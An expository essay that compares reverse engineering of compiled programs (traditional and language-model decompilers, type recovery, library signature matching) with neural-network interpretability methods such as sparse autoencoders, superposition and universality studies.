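The same source can also produce very different binaries. In Dive into Systems' *7.7. Arrays*, an almost identical function compiles to 21 instructions, which keep the counter and total in memory instead of registers. Ideally, a decompiler would print nearly the same C for both versions.

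Traditional decompilers sometimes get a program's behaviour wrong. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) describes most of these errors as fairly predictable. For instance, if a compiler uses the return register for temporary storage, the decompiler may add a return value to a function that has none. An analyst can learn to watch for such patterns.

### Readable code with different behaviour

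Language models are well suited to choosing the most natural of many possible source texts because they have learned from a great deal of human-written code. Of the 394 primary studies that Shimane and colleagues classified, 117 use machine learning, mainly to recover names, tidy up decompiler output or translate whole functions. Conventional methods still dominate the earlier stages, such as translating the program into an internal language and rebuilding loops.

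Some of these models read assembly directly, while others rewrite the output of a traditional decompiler. *SoK* compared eight systems and found that rewriting worked much better. On average, 36% of the functions from the rewriting systems passed their tests, compared with 3% to 7% for the three systems that read assembly. The comparison covered nine kinds of processor, which put models trained on assembly for only one kind at a disadvantage.

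*Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) shows how readable decompiled code can be incorrect. Its example function splits a number into two factors, and for 10 it returns 5 and 2. Ghidra's version is correct but has a `goto` and names such as `iVar1`. LLM4Decompile, a language model trained for decompilation, produced a short, tidy loop but left out the check that the two factors multiply to the original number, so its version returns 3 and 3 for 10.

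Researchers therefore need separate measures for readability, recompilability and semantic correctness. Readability scores come from human ratings, language models or features of the code such as its nesting. In *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), the re-compilation rate measures whether a compiler accepts the code, and the re-executability rate measures whether the code then gives the expected results in tests. Semantic correctness means behaving the same as the original program on every valid input, which a finite set of tests can only approximate.

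Similarity to the original source code is a poor substitute for any of these tests. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) tested a Meta model on 1,024 randomly generated programs and found that text-similarity scores were at best weakly related to correctness.

A decompiler that scores best on one measure can do badly on another. *SoK* tested decompilers on 45,000 samples, made by compiling 500 C functions in different ways. Agent4Decompile, which corrects its code using compiler errors and test runs, had the best test results. Of its functions, 64% compiled with the inputs and outputs that the rest of the program expected, and 58% passed the tests, but its code was hardly more readable than Ghidra's. FidelityGPT improved readability the most, but only 35% of its functions passed the tests. *SoK* ran both systems with Gemma 4, a fairly small model, so they might do better on both measures with a stronger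 one. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which language-model decompilers produced code that was easier to understand than that of commercial tools but had 52.2% lower functional correctness.

Decompiled code can also pass the tests and still behave differently from the original. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, examined `decode6`, a function that converts an index into a position in a grid. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. Versions from LLM4Decompile and SK2Decompile passed all ten tests supplied with the function, but none reached the last band. For one index in a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the original returns column 12, row 6, while SK2Decompile's version returns column 8, row −2, which doesn't exist.

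To find such errors, Liu and colleagues used a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs to find ones that reach new parts of the code. They ran the original and the decompiled function on the same inputs and compared return values, changes to memory and crashes. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that had passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently on at least one of these inputs. More inputs might have exposed more errors. They also decompiled 291 functions from real software libraries on GitHub, which came without tests.

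| Decompiler | Output compiles | Output compiles and matches the original on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% |
| DeGPT with a Qwen model, editing Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% |
| SK2Decompile, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 41% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly alone | 41% | 28% |

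Almost all of the functions from Ghidra that compiled also behaved like the originals. More of LLM4Decompile's functions compiled, but nearly a third of the ones that compiled behaved differently from the originals. Comparing the tools only by how much of their output compiles would therefore favor the wrong one.

Errors of this kind can hide the vulnerabilities a security analyst is looking for. Liu and colleagues also tested decompilers on 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities. LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183 of them, and in 25 of those, an input that crashed the original no longer caused a crash. This didn't happen with any of Ghidra's versions. An analyst who carefully studied one of those 25 versions could reasonably conclude that the function was safe.

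Ghidra prints placeholders where it cannot determine something, such as `undefined4` for a four-byte value of unknown type. These show the analyst where to look more closely. Most of the language models replaced them with specific types and names. Some outputs contained inventions, meaning fields, types or called functions that were in neither the original source nor the model's input. On the GitHub functions, 53% of compiled outputs with inventions behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without. Hard functions may lead to both inventions and errors, so this doesn't prove that the inventions caused the errors.

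Neither Liu and colleagues nor *SoK* tested the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench suggest that the newest agents recover a program's behaviour much more reliably, but SRE-Bench does not score decompiled code, so these results do not show how often the agents make errors when decompiling.

### Checking a model's output against the binary

Because the original binary is still available, a system can generate several answers and look for the best match. Shypula and colleagues had their model write many versions of each function, discarded those that did not compile, and used a second model to judge which remaining version's machine code was closest to the original. The first model was right about 60% of the time with one version per function, and at least one version was right 88% of the time when it wrote 32.

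The full system's code passed the tests for 83.9% of optimised, stripped functions from the public collection ExeBench, compared with 26.0% for the strongest earlier model. The 83.9% probably overstates how often the code was correct, because the inadequate tests for `decode6` came from the same collection. But for 70.9% of the functions, the code compiled to exactly the same bytes as the original, which is much stronger evidence that it was correct.

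Small error rates in individual functions add up over a whole program. *PCodeTrans* (2026) also compiles and runs its output to find mistakes. On stripped copies of Coreutils, the basic Linux command-line tools, more than 96% of its functions behaved correctly, but only 25.92% of the complete programs did. If each function has a 96% chance of being right and errors are independent, a program with 33 functions has about a 26% chance (0.96³³) of being entirely right.

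An analyst who has no tests can use Faultless, a tool built by Dramko and colleagues, to compare a language model's version of a function with a traditional decompiler's. It tries to prove that the two versions do the same thing for all inputs. On pairs that should have matched, it succeeded for 51% of unoptimised functions and 43% to 45% of optimised ones, usually in under a second. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the versions differ. In a separate test, it wrongly reported equivalence less than 1% of the time, so a successful proof is good evidence that they match.

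### What a reader of weights has to do without

Decompilers depend on knowledge recorded before the program under study was written. Processor makers document what every instruction does, so a decompiler can translate `add (%rdi,%rcx,4),%edx` correctly without information about what the numbers represent, such as prices. A neural network's architecture also defines its operations exactly, but almost every weight is used in the same kind of multiplication and addition, so knowing the operations does not help a researcher tell what a particular weight contributes to the network's behaviour.

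Decompilers also produce code in a language that people already read and write. A programmer who sees a loop over an array understands it at once, even if all the names are missing. Interpretability researchers have no such language for networks, so they have to develop the vocabulary as they work.

An established language also provides training data. Shypula and colleagues compiled existing C functions and decompiled the results to make about 1.35 million training examples, each with the original human-written code as the answer. Ordinary trained networks have no source code to use this way.

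## Recovering variables from memory and features from activations

Interpretability researchers look for features in activations much as reverse engineers look for variables in memory. Olah thinks finding variables matters more than dividing a program into functions. A program written as one giant function might be hard to follow, but Olah finds the idea of a program without coherent variables "terrifying".

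### Finding variables from the way code uses memory

A binary's variables are stored in registers or in memory. Some have fixed addresses, while others occupy memory that the program requests as it runs. Local variables are usually on the stack, a region of memory where each running function has its own space. Instructions locate them by their distance from an address held in a register.

*TIE* (Lee, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2011) works out variables and types from such instructions. In outline, its example function takes the addresses of a text and a number, stores the text's length in the number, and returns one less than that length.

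| Clue in the machine code | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Instructions read memory 8 and 12 bytes above the address in `ebp` | The function has two parameters |
| Other instructions use memory 12 bytes below that address | It has a local variable |
| The function passes one parameter to `strlen`, which measures a text | This parameter is the address of a text |
| It stores the result of `strlen` where the other parameter points | That parameter is the address of an unsigned number |
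| It subtracts 1 from the number and puts the result in the local variable | The local variable is probably an unsigned number |

TIE turns each clue into a constraint on unknown types and solves all the constraints together. If the clues do not determine a type, TIE gives a range. For the local variable in the example, the range runs from "any 32-bit value" to "unsigned 32-bit number". The Hex-Rays decompiler of the time labeled the variable a signed number.

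On 87 Linux programs, TIE's answers for pointers, arrays and structures were compatible with the original type about 90% of the time, compared with less than 45% for Hex-Rays. A vague range of types is more likely to be compatible, but TIE's answers were also closer to the original types on average.

Structures are particularly hard to recover. A structure groups several values, called fields, such as the x and y coordinates of a point. Setting y to 4 may compile to an instruction that writes 4 at an address four bytes past the start of the point. The same instruction could also fill an element of an array or set a separate variable. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows Hex-Rays splitting such a point into two unrelated variables.

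Optimisation makes variables harder to recover. A compiler may use one register for an address at the start of a function and for a number at the end. It may also stop keeping a fixed reference point for the stack, so the same variable appears at different distances from the stack pointer as the function runs.

### Predicting types from other programs

Constraints reveal little about a variable that the program hardly uses, so some tools learn from programs whose types are known. Debin, an early example, uses a statistical model that predicts the properties of related variables together, so evidence about one can affect the others. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Edge of Function*, say that Debin does not perform well on real-world programs. They found that nearly half of all variables pass through more than one function, so their own tool, ByteTR, tracks values across functions.

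Seidel, Thomas and Rieck (2026), in *Practical Type Inference*, use a simpler method. Their tool, XTRIDE, searches a database for the sequences of decompiled code on either side of a variable. A match can provide the real type with all its field names, but XTRIDE cannot suggest a type that is missing from the database.

*LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guess the layout of a structure, then tests the guess by running the code. For example, an eight-byte field could hold either an address or a large number. LOHRE runs the function once with a valid address in the field and once with a plain number. If the function tries to read memory at the location stored in the field, the run with the number crashes, which is good evidence that the field holds an address.

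| Tool and test | What counts as correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ByteTR, 163,643 binaries | A type from a short list | 75.84% (average precision) |
| XTRIDE, functions seen in training | The full original type | 98.26% |
| XTRIDE, functions not seen in training | The full original type | 68.66% |
| LOHRE, RealType collection | The layout of a whole structure | 57.85% |
| LOHRE, Windows components | The layout of a whole structure | 35.6% |

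The percentages measure different things. ByteTR only has to recognise that a variable points to a structure, not which structure it points to. XTRIDE's overall accuracy is 90.15%, but most of the functions in its test also appeared in its training data, so 68.66% is a better guide to unfamiliar software.

Without test runs, LOHRE's accuracy fell to 19.28% on RealType and 9.2% on the Windows components. Its tests cost about $0.03 and took nearly seven minutes per function. Jiang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might make better guesses.

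No tool could score perfectly, because different types, like different loops, can compile to the same instructions. In *TRex*, Bosamiya, Woo and Parno (2025) compiled a function that finds the address of a character in a text and another that adds two 64-bit numbers, and got the same machine code for both. A function with two separate local variables and one that kept the same values in a structure also compiled to the same code as each other. Code elsewhere in the program may show which types the source used, but it doesn't always.

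Bosamiya and colleagues therefore built TRex to find types that fit what the code does, whether or not the programmer used them. It did better than Ghidra on 123 of 125 binaries, but by a measure they had to devise themselves, because a comparison with the original types would have penalised answers that described the behaviour equally well.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

If each neuron stood for one feature, researchers could treat neurons much as analysts treat variables. Olah explains that this sometimes happens because the function that replaces negative results with zero acts on each neuron separately, which makes it useful for a network to give a feature its own neuron. Similarly, processors work on whole bytes, so programmers and compilers rarely scatter a value across unrelated bits.

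Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a residual stream, a set of activations to which each layer adds its results. No operation in the residual stream treats neurons separately, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons. Even in layers that do treat neurons separately, many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Superposition is the leading explanation. A network that has to represent five features with only two neurons can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have an overlap of cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and have an overlap of cos 144° ≈ −0.81.

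To read a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results.

| Feature | Direction (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Reading for a car alone | Reading for a car and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| Dog | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Text | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Face | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Snow | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

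Neuron 1's activation rises for cars, dogs and snow and falls for text and faces. Someone who studied only this neuron would find no sensible description of it, although every feature has a definite direction in activation space.

When only a car is present, the network can remove the false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. This leaves 0.69 for the car and zero for everything else. When a car and text appear together, the same steps leave 0.31 for the dog, which is absent, and zero for both the car and the text. Superposition therefore works well only if most features are absent most of the time.

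The evidence that large language models use superposition is indirect. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat superposition as a hypothesis and cite work in which neurons responded to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### How many directions fit

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all exactly perpendicular. If small overlaps are acceptable, it has room for vastly more. Suppose that each direction consists of d numbers, each chosen at random as +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two such directions is the average of d random values of +1 or −1, most of which cancel out. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the overlap is larger than ε in either direction is at most

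2e^(−dε²/2)

N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with too much overlap is less than N²e^(−dε²/2). If N is at most e^(dε²/4), the expected number is below 1. At least one choice of N directions must then have no such pair, because if every choice had one or more, the average would be at least 1.

The number of possible directions grows exponentially with d. For overlaps of up to 0.2, the formula guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000. A network could not use all of them at once, because even small overlaps add up when many features are active.

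### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to break activations down into features. It starts with activations h from one place in the model, recorded while the model processes a large amount of text. From the d numbers in h, it calculates m feature strengths, where m is often four to eight times d:

z = f(W_in h + b)

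As before, f replaces negative results with zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activations from the feature strengths:

ĥ = W_out z

Each column of W_out is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W_in, b and W_out to reduce the loss, averaged over all the recorded activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are used at once. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two.

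Training penalises the total strength of the active features, although penalising their number would be more natural. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the number unchanged, so the number doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. But the SAE could reduce total strength without using fewer features, by making all strengths tiny and all directions very long. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

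The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the measured strength is 0.9. Newer versions avoid this. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features, with k commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and leave strengths above it unchanged.

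The directions that training produces have no names, so a person or a language model labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Barez and colleagues recommend testing the label by changing the model's activations. Removing the feature should remove the corresponding behaviour, activating it should produce that behaviour, and neither change should affect much else.

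### What sparse autoencoders found and missed

Early results were encouraging. In 2023 researchers found that SAE features in small language models were easier to interpret than neurons. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and changed its behaviour by strengthening some of them.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempt to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. On unfamiliar kinds of request, classifiers based on SAE features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. The team then made SAE research a lower priority, although Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models.

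SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions reduced its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The SAE evidently missed information that GPT-4 uses, and no list of labelled features can show what that information was.

The features an SAE finds depend on choices unrelated to the model, such as the size of the SAE. When researchers give an SAE more features, one feature often splits into several. A feature for "bank" may split into separate features for investment banks and river banks, which is an improvement, or into several that only recognise the word in different contexts. No SAE size is known to be correct.

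Absorption is harder to notice. An SAE may have a feature for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a feature for that word activates instead and also represents its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower when one feature is active than when two are. Anyone who used the general feature to find words starting with S would miss some of them without knowing it.

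According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values often share fewer than half of their features, although common and clear features tend to reappear. In poorly tuned SAEs, 10% to 50% of the features rarely or never activate.

The pentagon shows why better training can't remove all of these problems. The activations for a car with text are exactly 0.62 times the direction for a dog. An SAE can therefore reconstruct them perfectly by representing them as a weak dog, and it is penalized for a total strength of 0.62 instead of 2. Mathematical guarantees that such methods will find the true features generally require the directions to be close to perpendicular, which they probably aren't in large language models.

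The strongest reply to the Google DeepMind result is that Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the wrong task. Researchers can train a linear probe only for a concept they have already thought of and found examples of. Barez and colleagues accept that probes are the more direct tool for known concepts and see SAEs as a way to discover unknown ones. This division is reasonable, but it makes success harder to measure because nobody has a list of the features an SAE should discover.

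Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better with the same number of active features, but this does not reliably make them better at practical tasks. In 2026 researchers trained a language model further together with its SAE, while forcing the feature directions to be perpendicular. Each activation then had only one description in terms of features. However, these descriptions apply to the altered model, which may represent things differently from the original.

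### Taking the weights apart instead

An SAE describes activations at one place but not how the model calculated them. Transcoders come closer to describing the calculation because they learn to predict the output of part of a layer from its input, using sparse features in between. Barez and colleagues report that transcoders perform at least as well as SAEs. A cross-layer version, whose features can contribute to several later layers, takes a lot of compute to train and still fails to capture much of the model's behavior. When cross-layer features fully replaced the corresponding parts of an 18-layer model, the modified model's most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

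Parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. Researchers at Apollo Research introduced one such method in January 2025. It writes the weights as a sum of components:

W = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

Training optimizes the components so that they add up to the original weights, each one is simple, and only a few matter for any one input. In a later version, the basic component of a weight matrix is uvᵀ, which reads the activations along direction v and writes the result along direction u. The method tests which components matter for an input by weakening the others by random amounts and checking that the output barely changes.

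The components must reproduce the whole weight matrix, so this method leaves nothing out, whereas an SAE leaves out part of the activations. In small models built to have known mechanisms, the method recovered components that matched those mechanisms. But a matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices in infinitely many ways. The choice among them depends on the assumption that a network uses few of its mechanisms at a time, which is similar to the assumption behind SAEs.

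### Why variables are easier to find than features

Machine code contains direct evidence of where most variables begin and end. The instruction `add (%rdi,%rcx,4),%edx` in the price example reads four bytes, which shows that each value is four bytes long. Variables also normally occupy separate bytes, so changing one does not change its neighbours.

Weights provide no such boundaries. A neuron typically receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, and no operation reads only the activations that belong to one feature. One could even rotate all the activations in the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match, and the network would produce the same outputs from different activation values.

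Some protected binaries come closer to superposition. Slowinska, Haller and colleagues studied programs protected by splitting one variable across several memory locations or mixing two variables together. They found this protection very vulnerable to automated analysis, although they could not recover every variable without errors. This offers only limited hope for networks, because these programs started out with definite variables, while a network may never have had a definite list of features.

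Some questions about compiled programs also have several correct answers. In the functions that Bosamiya and colleagues compiled, for example, a value can be correctly described as either an address or a number. Both descriptions apply to the same eight bytes and are consistent with everything the function does. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by contrast, can yield different numbers of features with different directions, and neither accounts for everything in the activations.

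Olah wants a definition of "feature" that includes a car detector but excludes a detector for cars and cats, which looks like an arbitrary mixture. One definition he suggests is the independent units into which a network's activations can be divided. This works only if the activations have such units, and experiments on individual features cannot establish that they do. For example, researchers have found a direction in language models that affects how likely they are to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that the models may also represent refusal in ways nobody has found.

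## Recognising parts that have been seen before

Reverse engineers don't have to work out every function in a binary from scratch. Programmers use libraries, collections of ready-made functions for common jobs such as copying text. The linker often copies the library functions a program needs into the binary. Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* estimates that library functions make up half of an average program. With one compiler, a program that only prints "Hello, world!" contained 58 library functions and one written by the programmer.

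An analyst who recognises a library function can ignore it or, as The IDA Pro Book's *Library Recognition Using FLIRT Signatures* points out, learn what it does from its manual page. Interpretability researchers would save similar work if different networks contained the same features and circuits, because they could explain each one once and reuse the explanation when they recognised it in a new model.

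### How FLIRT recognises a function

IDA Pro has recognised library functions automatically since 1996, according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*. The method is called FLIRT, short for Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology, and Hex-Rays still uses its core ideas.

A plain byte-by-byte comparison would fail because the same library function differs slightly from one program to the next. When a compiler produces a library file, it doesn't yet know the addresses of the other functions that each function calls, so it leaves zeros in their place. The linker later fills in the addresses, which depend on what else is in the program. FLIRT ignores these bytes. For example, the pattern for a function called `_registerbgidriver` starts like this:

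`558BEC0EFF7604..........59595DC3`

Each pair of characters stands for one byte, and the dots mark five bytes that can have any value. A full pattern covers the first 32 bytes of a function. FLIRT stores the patterns in a tree where functions that begin alike share a branch, so it doesn't have to compare every place in the program with every pattern.

Different functions can have the same first 32 bytes. FLIRT then looks for other differences.

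| What the two functions share | What FLIRT compares next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern | A checksum of the following bytes, up to the next one that can change | `_chmod` and `_access` |
| The pattern and the checksum | A later byte that differs between them | `_tolower` and `_toupper` |
| All the bytes that cannot change | The names of the functions they call | `_strlwr` and `_strupr` |
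| All of these | Nothing | `_remove` and `_unlink` |

The functions `_strlwr` and `_strupr` convert text to lower and upper case. Their code differs only in that the first calls `_tolower` and the second calls `_toupper`, so FLIRT has to identify the called function first and may need a second pass through the program. The last row of the table shows a collision, in which a library has two names for the same code. The person who makes the signature file then has to choose which functions to include.

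Short functions can easily cause false matches. A function that only returns zero looks the same in thousands of unrelated programs. Hex-Rays considers a wrong name worse than a missing one, so FLIRT leaves out functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to something with a name. FLIRT also misses some functions it should find. For example, some linkers replace one kind of call instruction with equivalent instructions, which changes bytes that the pattern treats as fixed.

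In Hex-Rays' own test, FLIRT recognised all but one of the functions in the "Hello, world!" program and made no false matches. The program is tiny, so this result is weak evidence of FLIRT's accuracy on ordinary software. A match also doesn't cover the whole function, because the checksum stops at the next byte that can change. If someone had altered the code after that point, FLIRT could still give the function its usual name.

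### Different versions, compilers and settings

FLIRT needs signatures from the right version of a library, compiled in much the same way. This is a particular problem for malware written in Rust, whose compiler normally copies all libraries into the binary. Microsoft's *Unveiling RIFT* (2025) describes a small file downloader written in both C++ and Rust. The C++ version had fewer than 100 functions and the Rust version almost 10,000. Part of the difference comes from the build settings, which left the C++ version's library code in separate files.

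Microsoft's tool RIFT searches a Rust binary for traces of the compiler version and the libraries. It then downloads the same versions, compiles them and makes FLIRT signatures from the result. In the ransomware RALord, these signatures identified most of the library code in the main function. If the versions are unknown, RIFT can use a looser comparison, which can take hours and produces more false matches.

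Signatures also fail when the compiler inlines a library function, because no separate function remains to recognise. In *Learning to Find Usages of Library Functions in Optimized Binaries*, Ahmed, Devanbu and Sawant (2021) describe a program that uses `strcpy` to copy the text "/mgmt/". The compiler replaced the call with instructions that write the characters directly into memory as numbers. Ghidra recognised three other calls in the same function but not this one. A language model Ahmed and colleagues trained to find such cases was right 64% of the time and found 46% of them.

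Similarity search allows for more variation than signatures do. Ghidra's search tool, BSim, translates each function into p-code, which removes differences such as the choice of registers. It then describes the function by a list of small features, such as an operation and the operations that supply its inputs. Two functions score close to 1 if they share most of their features, and rare features count for more. *Assessing the Effects of Source Language on Binary Similarity Tools* (Doty and Kulkarni, 2025) measured how often BSim included the right function among its 1,000 closest matches.

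| Function searched for | Functions in the database | Found, C | Found, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | Unoptimised | 100% | 93.6% |
| Moderately optimised | Highly optimised | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Unoptimised | Highly optimised | 66.6% | 32.4% |

Optimisation clearly matters, but the gap between C and Rust is harder to interpret. The database of highly optimised C code had 11,659 functions, so 1,000 candidates made up almost 9% of it. The equivalent Rust database was nearly ten times larger, which made the Rust test harder. An analyst couldn't check 1,000 candidates by hand in either language.

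Newer tools use neural networks to turn each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions compiled from the same source code. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, tested nine of them. Each tool was given a function and had to find its match among 10,000 others, which could have been compiled with a different compiler, with different settings or for a different kind of processor. On binaries with inlining, the best tool, which reads decompiled code, ranked the right function first in 84.7% of searches. SAFE, another of the nine, did so in 3.7%. With 100,000 functions to search, the best tool's figure fell to 77.8%.

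These figures apply only to larger functions, because Shi and colleagues excluded every function with fewer than five basic blocks. This reduced their collection from 27.8 million functions to 7.3 million. The price function has four blocks, so they would have excluded it. Inlining was again the main source of errors. When only the optimisation level differed, more than 80% of the two best tools' failures involved functions into which the compiler had copied different code at each level.

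The tools did less well on real devices. Shi and colleagues searched for 54 functions with known vulnerabilities among 3.7 million functions in the built-in software of routers and similar equipment. They combined the two best tools and looked at the top 25 results for each function. On average, 63.6% of these came from the same source code as the vulnerable function, and the search found 75.9% of all such copies. But when the researchers examined 500 confirmed copies, only 56% had the vulnerability. The others came from versions in which programmers had fixed it or not yet introduced it.

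Some newer tools compare a library's source code directly with a binary, without compiling the library first. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) reports that one such tool found the right function in 158 of 208 cases, compared with 143 for an earlier tool.

Even a correct match can lead to a wrong conclusion about which libraries a program contains. Many libraries include copies of the same standard functions, so finding one doesn't reveal which library it came from. *LibDB* (2022), which describes a tool for detecting libraries, reports that such functions caused many false positives.

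### Library code in Snowboard Kids

Matches are most useful when someone can check them exactly. *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026) describes a matching decompilation of Snowboard Kids, a project to write source code that compiles to the same bytes as the original. More than a hundred pieces of the game's source code came from `libultra`, Nintendo's standard library for the console, and others came from an audio library. Tools such as *n64sym* can find probable library functions by searching a game for code from Nintendo's development kit.

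Versions of the library source code are available online, so the project could reuse it. AI agents did this well in the early stages, once Lewis had stopped them from decompiling the same functions again from scratch. Lewis told them to start from the library source and try every plausible kit version and compiler option before writing any code themselves. A false match did little harm, because source code for the wrong function would not compile to the right bytes.

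### Do different networks learn the same parts?

The universality hypothesis holds that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits. *Zoom In* proposed it in 2020 as a speculative claim. If it is true, researchers might eventually compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new model. If every network is different, they would do better to develop automatic methods than to study individual circuits by hand.

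Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. Suppose each is given a list of ten whole numbers between 1 and 10 and checks whether every number appears exactly once. One could sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, while the other looks for duplicates. Two networks could also follow the same method but spread the work differently across their neurons.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image-recognition networks with the same architecture and the same pictures but different random starting weights. All four were right about 59% of the time. The researchers recorded how strongly each neuron responded to a large set of pictures and compared neurons in different networks by their correlation:

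r = average of (x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ) / (σₓσᵧ)

Here x and y are the two neurons' activations for the same picture, μ is a neuron's average activation and σ measures how much its activation varies. A correlation of 1 means the activations rise and fall exactly together. In the first layer, some neurons had a counterpart in another network with a correlation close to 1, while the best match for others was only about 0.3. On average, matches were strongest in the first layer and weakest in the fourth.

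Li, Yosinski and colleagues found that groups of neurons were more alike across networks than single neurons were. Two networks often had groups that carried much the same information but split it differently among their neurons. For example, one network might use six neurons to represent faces and another five, which would leave one of the six without a match.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did a similar test on five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on the same text from different random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and found the neuron in every other version that correlated best with each neuron. With so many neurons to choose from, some will match fairly well by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of neurons from that of the real match. They called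 a neuron universal if more than 0.5 remained.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.2% in the small version. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, but the share is low for models with the same architecture and training text. Universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. One responded almost only when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical texts. The low share is weaker evidence against universal features than against universal neurons, because two models could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons.

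Two studies from 2025 followed such similarities through training. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* found that universal neurons appeared early in five GPT-2 models and that more than 80% were still universal at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse. *Embryology of a Language Model* compared four small language models trained from different seeds. Maps of their internal structure had the same overall layout, including a fin-shaped group of tokens related to spacing. But the fin developed differently across the models, with some tokens breaking away from the main body during training in only two of them. The researchers had studied only one of the models closely and could not explain the difference.

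The evidence on whole algorithms is also mixed. Gurnee and colleagues cite studies in which small networks learned different algorithms for the same task. Among larger models, the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The Pythia models, another family of language models, use a different circuit.

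### Carrying an explanation from one model to another

A library function in a new binary is a copy of code that someone has already written and documented. If the match is correct and the version is the same, the documentation applies in full. Two networks trained separately have no common original, so a match between their features is only a statistical resemblance. Even when two neurons' activations have a correlation of 0.7, one accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.7² = 0.49). Correlation also measures only what makes a neuron respond, so researchers have to test the neuron's effect on the rest of the network again in each model, for instance by removing the neuron and observing how the output changes.

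In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a test for whether two models do a task in the same way that doesn't require describing how either one works. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside the circuit for the task, which should leave its method unchanged. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its own original than to those of the other model. If the variant is always closer to its original, the score is 0. If it is closer to each model about half the time, the score is near 1, and their methods count as equivalent.

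Sun and Toneva first tried this on the task of checking a list of ten numbers. They built networks by hand for six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same method scored high. The four sorting methods averaged 0.43 against one another but only 0.01 against the counting methods, so the test can also detect partial similarity.

On the sentences about John and Mary, average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families but 0.13 between them, which agrees with the earlier findings about their circuits. The largest Pythia model tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched one with 160 million, so researchers could study the smaller model and apply the explanation to the larger. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say why. They relied on earlier studies that had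 already found the circuits to make the variants, so the test may save researchers from explaining a second circuit but not from finding it.

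## Running the program to see what it does

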